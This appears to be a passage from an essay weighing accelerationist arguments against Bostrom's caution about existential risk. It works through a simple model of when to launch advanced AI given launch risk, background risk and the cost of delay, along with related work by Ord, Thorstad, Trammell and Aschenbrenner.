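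Verdon nearly concedes the main point elsewhere in the interview. He says companies adapt quickly because the badly run ones die, but nobody can apply the same pressure to countries, since it would be "devastating for people in that country". Applying it to a whole planet would presumably be worse. He illustrates the benefits of speed by imagining a test with two Earths, one that accelerates and one that doesn't. The test would be a good idea if we had a second Earth to fall back on, but we have only one.

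Andreessen's evidence has a similar gap. He lists problems that people solved by inventing something: electric light for darkness, vaccines for pandemics, and new crops for starvation. All of these problems recurred for centuries before people solved them, and each time survivors could keep working on a solution. The list is a good reason for confidence about the next ordinary problem, but it isn't evidence of how civilization would handle a problem that allows only one attempt.

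### Who would hold the brake

Accelerationists also argue that central control is worse than competition. In the founding notes, Verdon and bayeslord claim that officials try to steer a chaotic society with crude models and poor information, that reports lose accuracy on their way up a hierarchy, and that anyone who corrupts the top of the hierarchy corrupts all of it. Andreessen repeats the economist Friedrich Hayek's related argument that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among buyers and sellers and can't be gathered at the center.

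Hayek's argument is very good against someone who wants to set every price, but preventing one dangerous act requires much less knowledge. Verdon has moved some way towards this view. He says he once favored pure decentralization and now wants a balance, in which the center sends down only a few simple instructions, as the US Federal Reserve does when it sets an interest rate. A limit on the size of AI training runs would also be a simple instruction. He allows that some AI regulation may be reasonable one day but prefers none "until we figure out" how the technology works, although people more often treat that kind of ignorance as a reason for caution.

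The harder problem is enforcement. Hsu and Verdon argue that a limit on AI is useless if one country ignores it and pulls ahead. They conclude that the limit has to cover the whole world, and that whoever enforces it will have power over everyone. Verdon thinks such a position would attract the people who shouldn't hold it. He expects they would keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to manufacture public consent, and he says he would rather die than see this happen. He also thinks that if the United States and China agreed to a pause, they would keep developing AI in secret.

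So Verdon does recognize at least one irreversible catastrophe, and he reasons about it much as Bostrom reasons about extinction. Bostrom also counts a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe. They differ over which other catastrophes count. Verdon's remedy is to spread AI widely through open-source software and privately owned computers, so that no one can dominate everyone else. That should make tyranny less likely, but it also means more laboratories like those in the example above, and he doesn't say how he would weigh one danger against the other.

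Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to find a position between the two. He debated Verdon in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) and defended what he calls d/acc, where the d can stand for "defensive" or "decentralized". The a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes d/acc as accelerating more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. D/acc has a lot in common with the differential technological development that Bostrom recommended in 2002.

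### Whether standing still kills

Accelerationists could accept much of this and still prefer speed if slowness is deadly enough. Andreessen says that societies, like sharks, "grow or die", and Verdon's slogan on Manifold is "accelerate or die". Andreessen argues that without growth, people fight over shares of a fixed total, and society decays and finally collapses. According to the founding notes, any attempt to hold civilization in a static equilibrium is a recipe for catastrophic failure.

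Near the top of his manifesto, Andreessen quotes the economist Marian Tupy, who observes that humans have existed for 300,000 years and were foragers for the first 290,000. This is a problem for Andreessen, because it means the species lived with almost no growth for about 97% of its history and did not die out. Many individual societies did die out, and a modern economy with pensions and public debts to pay probably needs growth more than foragers did. But that concerns how countries stay stable and rich, and it would take further argument to show that humanity would end without growth.

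Verdon illustrates how a slow civilization could die by imagining the solar system drifting back into a part of the galaxy with more asteroids, which an advanced civilization could deflect and a backward one could not. This works as an argument against stopping forever, because a civilization that never develops will eventually meet something it can't handle. But it barely counts against waiting a few decades. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs strike roughly once every hundred million years, so waiting 50 years exposes humanity to about a one in two million chance of such an impact. To show that short delays are deadly, one would have to point to a much higher background risk, such as war.

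Cowen has better examples in poor societies, which have often collapsed because they couldn't cope with drought or because a richer neighbor conquered them. He thinks that if the United States stopped growing, many free countries would fall or cease to be free. Wiblin accepted that zero growth would be dangerous but doubted that raising growth from 4% to 8% would make anything more stable. Cowen answered that the United States was growing at only 2.7% in a boom year, far below any rate at which it might become unstable. That was a fair answer about ordinary growth in 2018, but it is less relevant to a technology whose developers hope to speed up everything else.

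### How long Cowen expects civilization to last

Cowen says that earlier drafts of *Stubborn Attachments*, which he worked on for about 20 years, had much more on existential risk. He cut that material because other books had covered the subject, and he still endorses most of what effective altruists have written about it. When Wiblin asked why he emphasized the rate of growth over ensuring that it never falls to zero, Cowen pointed to the word "sustainable" and said that a civilization whose growth goes to zero is "knocked out of the box".

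The rule "maximize sustainable growth" can cover both growth and safety when the two go together. Cowen thinks they usually do, and that in those cases people should pursue growth because they know how to. He calls nuclear weapons the number one issue but says he doesn't know what someone trying to reduce the danger would actually do. When growth and safety conflict, the rule doesn't settle what to do until people decide how much growth to give up for how much safety, and that depends on how long civilization could otherwise last.

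Cowen acknowledges that his argument for growth needs a time horizon that is neither too short nor too long. In a 2020 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen*, he recalls explaining in a lecture that growth has no time to compound if the end is near, but that if civilization could last for an immense time, "you just care about safety." He had guessed, half in jest, that humanity has another 700 or 800 years. A summary of one of his seminars, Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, also says that existential risk would far outweigh growth in his calculations on extremely long timescales.

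He bases his guess on the risk of war. He says a major war is unlikely in any given year but will come eventually, and he wonders what happens when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. He doesn't expect people to escape into space, because he thinks the speed of light and the difficulty of travel will prevent it. He grants that a "space optimist" could believe in a very long future without becoming obsessed with safety, but he thinks such a person would become obsessed with settling galaxies instead, and he distrusts arguments that imply life on Earth hardly matters.

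Cowen supports growth because he rejects the cosmic future that Bostrom and Verdon both believe in. If ten billion people lived through the 800 years of Cowen's future, that would make about 80 billion lives of a century each. Bostrom's most cautious estimate, for an Earth that stays habitable for a billion years, is 125,000 times as large. If every year of Cowen's future were worth the same, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point would justify a delay of only eight years, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's calculation.

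His horizon isn't very firm. In 2018 he told Wiblin that there was at least a 10% chance of civilization falling back to a much poorer and more violent state within a thousand years. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance means that civilization lasts about 9,500 years on average, while an average of 800 years means a 71% chance of collapse within a thousand. The two statements are compatible because he said "at least", but how much safety is worth could differ more than tenfold between them. Wiblin also argued that a high risk of destruction could probably be reduced a lot. Cowen agreed, but he doubted that anyone could do so by holding technology back. He said that even if a society of hobbits were the only way to avoid nuclear war, creating one would require a brutal totalitarian government, and the attempt might cause the war.

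He told Wiblin that growth comes in spurts, each driven by a technology with many uses, and that AI might help drive the next spurt before growth slowed again. He has since doubted that AI will bring sustained growth of even 10% a year. Discussing genetic engineering in Conversations with Tyler, he said that if civilization is on an acceptable path and an event possibly more important than nuclear weapons is coming, "probably we should be more worried than cheering." That reasoning seems to apply to advanced AI too. He added that regulation of genetic engineering would probably fail, because people would go abroad or buy on the black market.

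Someone who follows Cowen's rule also has less reason to hurry AI than one might expect. Cowen estimated that when the world economy was growing at around 4.8% a year, perhaps one percentage point came from new technology. Most of the rest came from better management and institutions, often in countries such as China and India that were catching up by using existing inventions. The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues instead that stopping AI would cut off the source of nearly all growth. A commenter replied that even if AI systems got no more intelligent after 2027, growth would accelerate to more than 5% a year as people adapted them to robotics and other uses. The commenter used to give economic growth a fairly high priority, but now gives it much less because growth above 10% a year seems close to inevitable to them.

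## How much extinction risk a year of delay is worth

Cowen's rule doesn't determine how much growth to give up for how much safety. A small model of when to launch advanced AI can, given the numbers, and it can represent both maxipok and growth maximization. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder (2021) with a minimalist version, which weighs the danger of launching against the dangers that build up while people wait. Binder's version includes no other loss from delay, and adding one accounts for what accelerationists care about.

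Suppose someone can launch an advanced AI whenever they like. The launch causes an existential catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the AI ends the other dangers, and the future goes well. While people wait, safety research lowers p at a rate k per year, but some other catastrophe strikes with yearly probability b, the background risk. Each year of delay also loses a fraction e of the future's value because everything good starts later.

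One more year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about k × p. It costs e + b, though only in the cases where the launch would have gone well, which have probability 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

k × p > (e + b) × (1 − p)

The two sides are equal when

p = (e + b) ÷ (k + e + b)

This value of p is the risk tolerance. The best policy is to launch as soon as the launch risk is at or below it.

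The table shows the results for different losses from waiting, assuming a launch risk that starts at 10% and halves every five years (k = 0.139). The starting risk and halving time are illustrative, not estimates.

| Case | Cost of delay per year (e) | Background risk per year (b) | Launch when risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic future | one billionth | 0.1% | 0.7% | 19 years |
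| Cosmic future, no other dangers | one billionth | 0 | 7 in a billion | 119 years |
| Future discounted at 1% a year | 1% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 2 years |
| Short horizon | 5% | 0.1% | 27% | none |

In the first case, delay itself loses a negligible amount of value, and nearly all the reason to launch comes from background risk. Waiting 19 years raises the chance of a good future from 90% to 97.4%. Five years would give 94.5% and ten years 96.5%, so most of the improvement comes early and the exact date hardly matters. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. A 14-year wait would give 97.2% in this example, almost as good as the best possible date.

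Without background risk, the wait grows to 119 years, though the last 70 years reduce the chance of disaster by only about one in ten thousand. This wait is far shorter than the ten million years of delay that Bostrom would accept for a percentage point of safety. He was calculating the longest delay worth accepting, and in this example the same gain in safety takes much less time. After a century, almost no launch risk remains.

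A 5% loss of value per year of delay would fit someone who cares only about the next twenty years or so. Waiting five years would halve the launch risk but leave them with 74% of the possible value, compared with 90% if they launched immediately. A rule that gave ruin no weight would leave p out of the calculation. Every year of waiting would then be pure loss, and anyone who followed the rule would launch even at a 99% risk.

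The number of future lives cancels out of the formula because it multiplies both sides of the inequality, as it does in Bostrom's comparison of delay with extinction. So the size of the stakes can't justify either an accelerationist's haste or Bostrom's caution. How much extinction risk a year of delay is worth depends on the share of the future that the delay uses up.

The length of the future does matter, because it helps determine that share. If every year is worth the same and the future lasts 800 years, Cowen's half-joking guess, each year of delay loses 1/800 of the future's value, or 0.125%. With b set to zero, since his guess already allows for war, the wait is still about 17 years. So Cowen and Bostrom could disagree about the length of the future by a factor of a million and give almost the same advice on when to launch. In this example, launching at once is justified only if each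 year of delay loses at least 1.5% of the future's value, which corresponds to a future of about 65 years. Someone who counts only people now alive is considering a future of roughly that length.

Discounting for time has a similar effect, as the third case shows. Even a 1% rate would cut the 19-year wait to about two years. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, but Bostrom admitted in a 2003 footnote that they may have to compromise if their actions could affect infinitely many people.

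### What the universe loses in a year

The figure of one billionth is a deliberate overestimate of the physical loss. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much of the universe moves out of reach each year. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls everything inside this limit the affectable universe and estimates that it contains 20 billion galaxies. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same distance and adds that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

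The limit moves inward by about one light-year per year. A sphere's volume varies with the cube of its radius, so the yearly loss is about

3 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

which agrees with Ord's figure of roughly one part in 5 billion. In absolute terms this is three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, grants that one might take this as a reason for "a grand strategy of haste", but argues that the relative loss is what matters. A million years of delay would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and it would take 50 million years to lose 1%. A billion years would lose about 20%. After 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain.

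These proportions also hold for spacecraft at any speed above about 2% of the speed of light. Slow ships reach far less matter in total (a thousandth as much at a tenth of light speed), but delay reduces it by the same proportion. A year spent making the ships even one part in 5 billion faster would therefore gain at least as much matter as the delay lost.

Stars also burn while nobody uses their energy. If they last, say, 5 billion years on average, each year of delay loses another one part in 5 billion. Ord suspects this loss matters less, because stars release under 0.1% of their mass as light, and an advanced civilization might get much more energy by dropping matter into black holes. Even counting all the lost starlight, the physical loss from delay is less than half a billionth a year.

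This depends on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Ord notes that current measurements fit that model to within about 10%, and that somewhat different kinds of dark energy would lead to similar limits. If the acceleration were a measurement error, there would be no fixed limit on how far we could reach, and we would lose even less by delaying.

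Ord extends the Kardashev scale to a fourth level, a civilization that uses the starlight of the whole affectable universe, about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Each year of delay puts one part in 5 billion of that out of reach, which is 8 × 10³⁶ watts, or about 400 billion trillion times what humanity uses now. But the fraction is the same as before, so an accelerationist who wants civilization to eventually capture as much energy as possible should accept the same 19-year wait as Bostrom. Maximizing energy use favors haste only if one cares mainly about how fast it grows over the next few decades, and Verdon's talk of galaxies gives no reason to do that.

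Rival civilizations could increase the loss from delay by settling some of those galaxies first. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that others won't have taken significant parts of it. *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds* (2017) observes that the more such civilizations there are, the sooner they fill the universe.

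A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that rivals surround us and expand at nearly the speed of light, and that their settlers will meet ours about a billion light-years out. If ours leave a year later, the meeting point shifts towards us by about half a light-year. The yearly loss is then

3 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1.5 billionths

This is several times Ord's figure but still tiny. A year's delay would reduce the future by 0.1% only if the frontier were about 1,500 light-years away, well inside the Milky Way.

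Astronomers haven't seen any such neighbours, but this is weaker evidence of their absence than it seems. Ord calculates that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would already be halfway to Earth when its first light arrived. One expanding at almost light speed would arrive almost as soon as anyone could see it. A hostile civilization would belong in the model as a background risk, and would be a reason for haste only to the extent that a launch could reduce that risk.

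### When maxipok favors speed

Under maxipok, it doesn't matter when a good future begins, so e is zero and the risk tolerance becomes b ÷ (k + b). Since b and k are both empirical, someone can share Bostrom's values completely and still want to launch quickly, if waiting adds little safety or is itself dangerous.

If waiting makes the launch no safer, k is zero and the risk tolerance is 100%. It is then best to launch now, because something else may destroy civilization in the meantime. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk of 10%, waiting is better only if k is above about 0.9% a year.

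The wait is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate pace. In the same example, it peaks at about 38 years when k is around 2.5% a year. Faster progress finishes the work sooner, so the wait drops to 19 years if the risk halves every five years and to six if it halves every year. Bostrom found the same pattern in his 2026 models, where both very slow and very fast safety progress favored an early launch.

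Nobody has measured k. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, infers a value from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if AI goes at full speed from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything, which it expects to take 18 months. It thinks a regime of outside safety assessors could lower this to about 40%. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce that improvement, safety research would have to remove 8.3% of the danger that lies ahead each month, halving it about every eight months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) estimates k at 0.060 to 0.117 a month, depending on how much one thinks a pause would help, which would halve the danger every six to twelve months.

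These rates are far faster than the five-year halving in the table. If they are right, even a launch risk of 75% would fall to the risk tolerance within six or seven years at Gan's rate, with b at 0.1%. But the rates are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, as Gan says, and someone who thinks the pause would achieve little should put k much lower.

Gan's model also shows why a late pause can do harm. It includes two kinds of danger. The first comes from each step to a more capable system, and depends on how far developers go, not how fast. The second comes from having the present system in use, and builds up month by month. A pause stops only the first. Early on, the present system is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, so a month of research reduces the risk a lot. By about month 16 of the 18, the present system is dangerous and research has little future danger left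 to reduce. At the usual level of safety research, a pause from then on makes catastrophe more likely, so maxipok favors continuing development.

A higher background risk, b, also shortens the wait. Raising b from 0.1% to 1% a year cuts the wait from 19 years to under three, and above 1.5% there should be no wait. Today's background risk is probably not that high, but Bostrom worries that it could rise just as AI approaches human ability, if specialized systems helped people make new bioweapons, put large numbers of autonomous drones in the air, or raised the stakes between great powers enough to start a war.

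Governments may also use a higher b than humanity should. Far more wars could destroy one country than could destroy everyone, so a government that cares mainly about its own survival has a higher b and will accept a riskier launch.

A pause might also never end. Since maxipok counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, the yearly chance that a pause becomes permanent belongs in b, along with war and disease. If that chance is 0.5% a year, the 19-year wait shrinks to about six years. The risk might instead come all at once, when a government first sets up the system to enforce a ban. In that case, the 19-year pause is worth starting only if the chance that it never ends is below about 7.6%, because a larger chance would outweigh the gain in safety.

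Bostrom describes how this might happen without anyone intending it. People may keep putting off the launch, the way a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or each generation in charge may be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, then leave the decision to a generation with the same preference. He thinks this risk is lowest when a leading company uses its head start to take extra precautions, since its pause ends when a competitor catches up. The risk is highest under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, because development could not continue anywhere.

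Advocates of slowing down say they want the pause to end. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, wants the United States and China to agree on a temporary one and told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." A temporary pause on improving the most capable models is the first and simplest of four options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A pause intended to be temporary could still become permanent, but a fixed end date or a test for resuming would reduce the part of b that comes from stagnation.

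A badly designed pause can even make k negative, so that launching after the wait is more dangerous than launching before it. If a government stops the training of new systems while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers may leap ahead when the pause ends, and Bostrom thinks such a leap would be riskier than steady progress.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that one person chooses the launch date for everyone. In practice, if one country waits, a rival may launch instead. Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A country acting alone could therefore delay the launch by about one of the 19 years, and the rest would require an agreement.

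In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it might end in catastrophe. The standard theory of when to make an uncertain investment predicts that they would hold back. Tan explains the difference by treating the situation as a race in which each side wants to move first, so neither may be willing to wait alone even when waiting would be best for everyone.

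Assuming that safety progresses at a steady rate is another simplification. Bostrom expects a burst of progress just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach that capability quickly and then pause before deploying it widely.

Gan's results support this less than one might expect. In the main version of the model, the best time to start a year's pause is at the beginning, when moving computing power from capability research to safety can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The beginning is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best start moves to around month nine only if half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless later, and then waiting helps only a little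 (a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%). But Gan's model starts when AI can already automate software engineering, so the two may differ less on the best calendar date for a pause than they seem to.

The model also fixes the launch date in advance, though people will learn more about the danger as they go. Bostrom adds safety tests to one of his models, in which a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails four tests out of five. Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they are good at exposing a very dangerous system. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. The value of this plan depends on whether the people in charge would stop after a failure.

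If background risk stays constant, the formula always leads to a launch sooner or later. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving without AI is about 37% after a thousand years and almost zero after ten thousand, so even a very dangerous launch eventually looks better than waiting. But people might make the world safer without AI. If background risk halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be finite, and civilization would have about an 87% chance of surviving it. If launch risk stayed at 20%, never launching would then give better odds of survival.

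A follower of maxipok could choose that only if civilization could still reach technological maturity by a slower route. Otherwise, those safe centuries would count as permanent stagnation.

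## How the answer changes if progress brings the end closer or danger never passes

In the launch model, each year of delay is a loss and a successful launch ends the other dangers for good. Both assumptions could be wrong. If progress brings humanity's end closer, a year of delay might lose nothing. And if the danger never passes, surviving this century is worth far less than Bostrom's numbers imply.

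### Reaching everything a year earlier

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research institute Forethought, Ord imagines that every kind of progress, from science to moral norms, moves a year ahead of schedule and stays there. He argues that the value of this change depends on how humanity ends, although it seems to benefit everyone who comes later because life has tended to get better over time.

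Take a civilization with five years left, whose yearly value rises steadily from 1 to 5. The table shows what happens if it jumps a year ahead.

| Case | Value of each remaining year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

If an asteroid is going to hit on a certain date, a civilization that speeds up its progress by a year swaps a year worth 1 for a year worth 6, which is a good trade. But if the civilization is going to destroy itself with a weapon it invents at the end of its fifth stage, speeding up means it invents the weapon a year early, and it loses the year worth 1 without gaining another.

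Ord works out the general case in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where the value of the future is the area under a curve of yearly value. If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year gains roughly the yearly value at the end minus the yearly value today. If the end also comes a year earlier, the advance loses a year at today's value, however good the later years are.

Progress wouldn't change when an asteroid hits or the Sun dies, but nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources might come sooner if progress did. Ord doesn't estimate which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't calling progress bad. He objects that historians' detailed evidence of rising living standards doesn't settle the question, because living standards would rise until the end in both cases.

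In the launch model, an end that moves with progress makes the cost of delay slightly negative, because waiting adds a year of life as it is now. (Anyone who thinks that suffering on factory farms makes the present worse than nothing should want to skip the year anyway.)

### Why a head start stays small

Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, nearly all of them ten times as valuable as the present year. If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by one year gains 9 times the value of the present year, because it replaces one year at today's level with one more at the later, higher level. The gain is the same if humanity has a billion years, since the years in between happen either way.

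Reducing existential risk works differently, because a catastrophe would eliminate all the years between it and the eventual end. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of the whole future, which is about 100,000 units if the future lasts a million years and 100 million if it lasts a billion.

According to Ord, for a species with a million years to live, advancing all progress by a year matters about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of survival. He thinks the survival improvement would be much easier to achieve, since the advance might take roughly a year's work by everyone alive.

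Accelerationists could answer that they want a permanently faster pace, not just a head start. Ord calls this a speed-up, and its value does grow with the length of the future. Going 1% faster for a million years leaves about 9,900 extra years at the end. But if civilization spends most of its time on a plateau, those extra years are hardly better than the average year they replace, so the gain is small. If faster progress also brings the end closer, a 1% speed-up loses about 1% of the entire future. A change also counts as a speed-up only if nobody would have made it later. Farming arose independently in at least five places, so the first farmers probably gave humanity only a head start.

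Ord suggests the most promising reply to his own argument. If civilization's final years are ten times as good as the present, advancing progress by a year gains the value of nine present years if the end date is fixed, and loses the value of one if the end comes a year sooner. The advance is then worthwhile on balance if the chance of a fixed end date is above 10%.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post responding to Ord, extends this idea by arguing that a civilization that destroys itself was probably young, badly governed and confined to one planet. Most of the value would then lie in futures ended by outside causes, so people should bet on those. The post admits that the bet could fail if, for example, self-destruction is 15 times as likely and the other futures are only 10 times as valuable.

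Spreading into space could make a head start far more valuable, since the final years of a civilization with billions of planets could be worth enormously more than ours. The length of the future, however, adds nothing to a head start's value. A civilization that survives until the stars burn out may also end in poverty, which would make an extra year at the end worth little. Ord notes that the ideal head start would bring forward civilization's growth without hurrying its decline, and that Bostrom had this kind in mind in 2003.

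So advancing progress may well do good on balance. It still has trouble competing with safety unless it also changes the risk.

### When danger never passes

Maxipok's payoff is enormous only if a civilization that survives the present danger then goes on to last for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, asks what happens if it doesn't. He starts from a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

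v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

People who worry about existential risk often think it is high. Ord puts it at one in six by 2100, and Thorstad takes 20% a century as his example. At 20%, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one, which is about half as long as Cowen's guess. At 0.1% a century, it would be worth 999v.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century goes up by f × r. Survival is worth this century plus everything after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r) ÷ r, or simply v ÷ r. The gain is therefore

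f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

At 20%, halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. The expected value of the future rises from 80% of 5v, or 4v, to 4.5v, a gain of half a century's value. Halving a 2% risk would gain the same amount. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and these effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's value.

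Bostrom valued a one-percentage-point reduction in risk at ten million years, but if humanity faces a 20% risk in every century, the same reduction is worth only five years. Reducing the risk by a trillionth of its present size would be worth less than one year of one person's life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

He also considers whether later centuries might be valuable enough to make the payoff from reducing risk huge again. In the simple model, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.1v. If the value of each century rises with the square of its number, so that the tenth is a hundred times as valuable as the first, the gain is 4.5v. If a civilization spread through space in all directions, value might grow with the cube, and the gain would be about 60v. But humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving twenty centuries at this level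 of risk, so it is unlikely to reach the most valuable ones.

People who think the danger is slight therefore have the strongest case for an astronomical payoff from reducing it. With square growth and a risk of 0.02% a century, the same relative reduction gains about five million centuries. This is awkward for anyone who argues that existential risk deserves priority because it is so high.

### A time of perils

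A high risk now is compatible with an astronomical payoff if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. If it survives this period, risk drops to a low level and stays there.

Thorstad calculates how much value would then be gained by reducing this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century. The table gives his results as multiples of this century's value.

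| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short, because otherwise humanity probably won't survive it, whatever anyone does this century. The risk afterwards also has to be tiny. For civilization to last another billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to one in ten million per century, which is two million times lower than 20%.

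Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such a fall. New technology created most of the present danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds them vague about how. Uniting the world's governments, for instance, would make leaders count everyone's lives, not just their own citizens'. This would make safety at most twenty times as important to the leaders of a country with 5% of the world's population, which is a large improvement but far less than a factor of two million.

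He sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing all the other risks. That argument matters a great deal here, and the launch model assumes it.

If the assumption is wrong, maxipok is a much weaker reason to put existential risk ahead of poverty or disease. Its advice about when to launch changes much less, because the size of the future cancels out of that decision. Suppose that a risk of 20% a century continued even after a successful launch, and that years before the launch were worth nothing compared with years after it. The best wait in the earlier example would then be about 13 years instead of 19.

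### Growing out of danger

Ord's formal treatment leaves open an argument for growth, because a civilization that jumps a year ahead might also skip the danger it would have faced in that year. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop this into a general argument that faster progress usually makes long-term survival more likely.

State risk is the danger from technology that already exists. Nuclear weapons, for example, could cause a catastrophe in any year that countries have them. Suppose technology must pass through three stages before life becomes safe, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%. If each stage lasts 50 years, humanity has about a 78% chance of surviving all three. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 88%. People alive at the time would see the yearly risk go up sooner and might well blame the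 faster progress, but they and their children would spend less time in danger. If progress stopped at any of the three stages, catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually.

This argument works only if there is a safe stage to reach. If there isn't, catastrophe is certain however fast we progress, and faster progress may bring it closer, as in Ord's case where the end date depends on the pace of progress.

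Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why a safe stage might exist by imagining a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. As society gets richer, extra consumption adds less and people have better lives to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls as people buy protection. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have claimed to find it in pollution, which tends to get worse as countries industrialize and better once they can afford to clean up.

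The curve requires safety spending to work well enough that risk would fall if people kept their consumption constant and put all their new wealth into safety. The benefits of consumption also have to level off fast enough that each doubling of income adds less well-being than the one before. If each doubling always adds the same amount, yearly risk still falls, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. The planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future, however, and in the paper's main example discounts it by 2% a year.

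That example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose the numbers so that risk is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall around the middle of this century. With these numbers, civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That's a small gain from such a leap. In the launch example, waiting five years raised the chance of a good future by 4.5 percentage points. The examples involve different dangers, but they suggest that a general speed-up can easily do less for survival than a few years of work on the most dangerous technology.

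### When the new technology is itself the danger

Much of the danger from AI may come from introducing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and it makes the effect of speed much less clear. If every new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, as in a model by the economist Charles Jones, inventing faster changes only when a disaster would happen. If hurrying makes each invention more dangerous, speed raises the total risk.

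The newest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that this rate can be finite if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the risk. But the rate isn't zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

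2PM takes this to mean that risk "is outrun". But a growth rate can be positive and still be lower than today's. Suppose that the dangerous period would last 50 years at the present pace, that existing technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year, and that new technology adds 0.4% a year at that pace, rising with the square of the pace. Humanity then has about a 78% chance of surviving the period. At half the pace, the period lasts 100 years, but the chance rises to 82%. At double the pace, it falls to 65%. Someone who cared only about survival would slow growth in this case, but not stop it.

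The paper also assumes that governments respond sensibly to risk. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner's original draft treats safety policy as if the whole world decided it together, which leaves out most of the problem. Without such coordination, he argued, countries afraid of conquest may spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that the danger from a race to build advanced AI depends partly on market structure and institutions.

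Shulman's objection applies especially to AI, where companies and countries are already competing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or reverse the benefit of speed, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

Thorstad also objected that Aschenbrenner's early draft treated consumption as the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction worry about technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their revised model, in which technology raises the risk directly, answers this objection. His point that safety technology can be dangerous too is harder to answer. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

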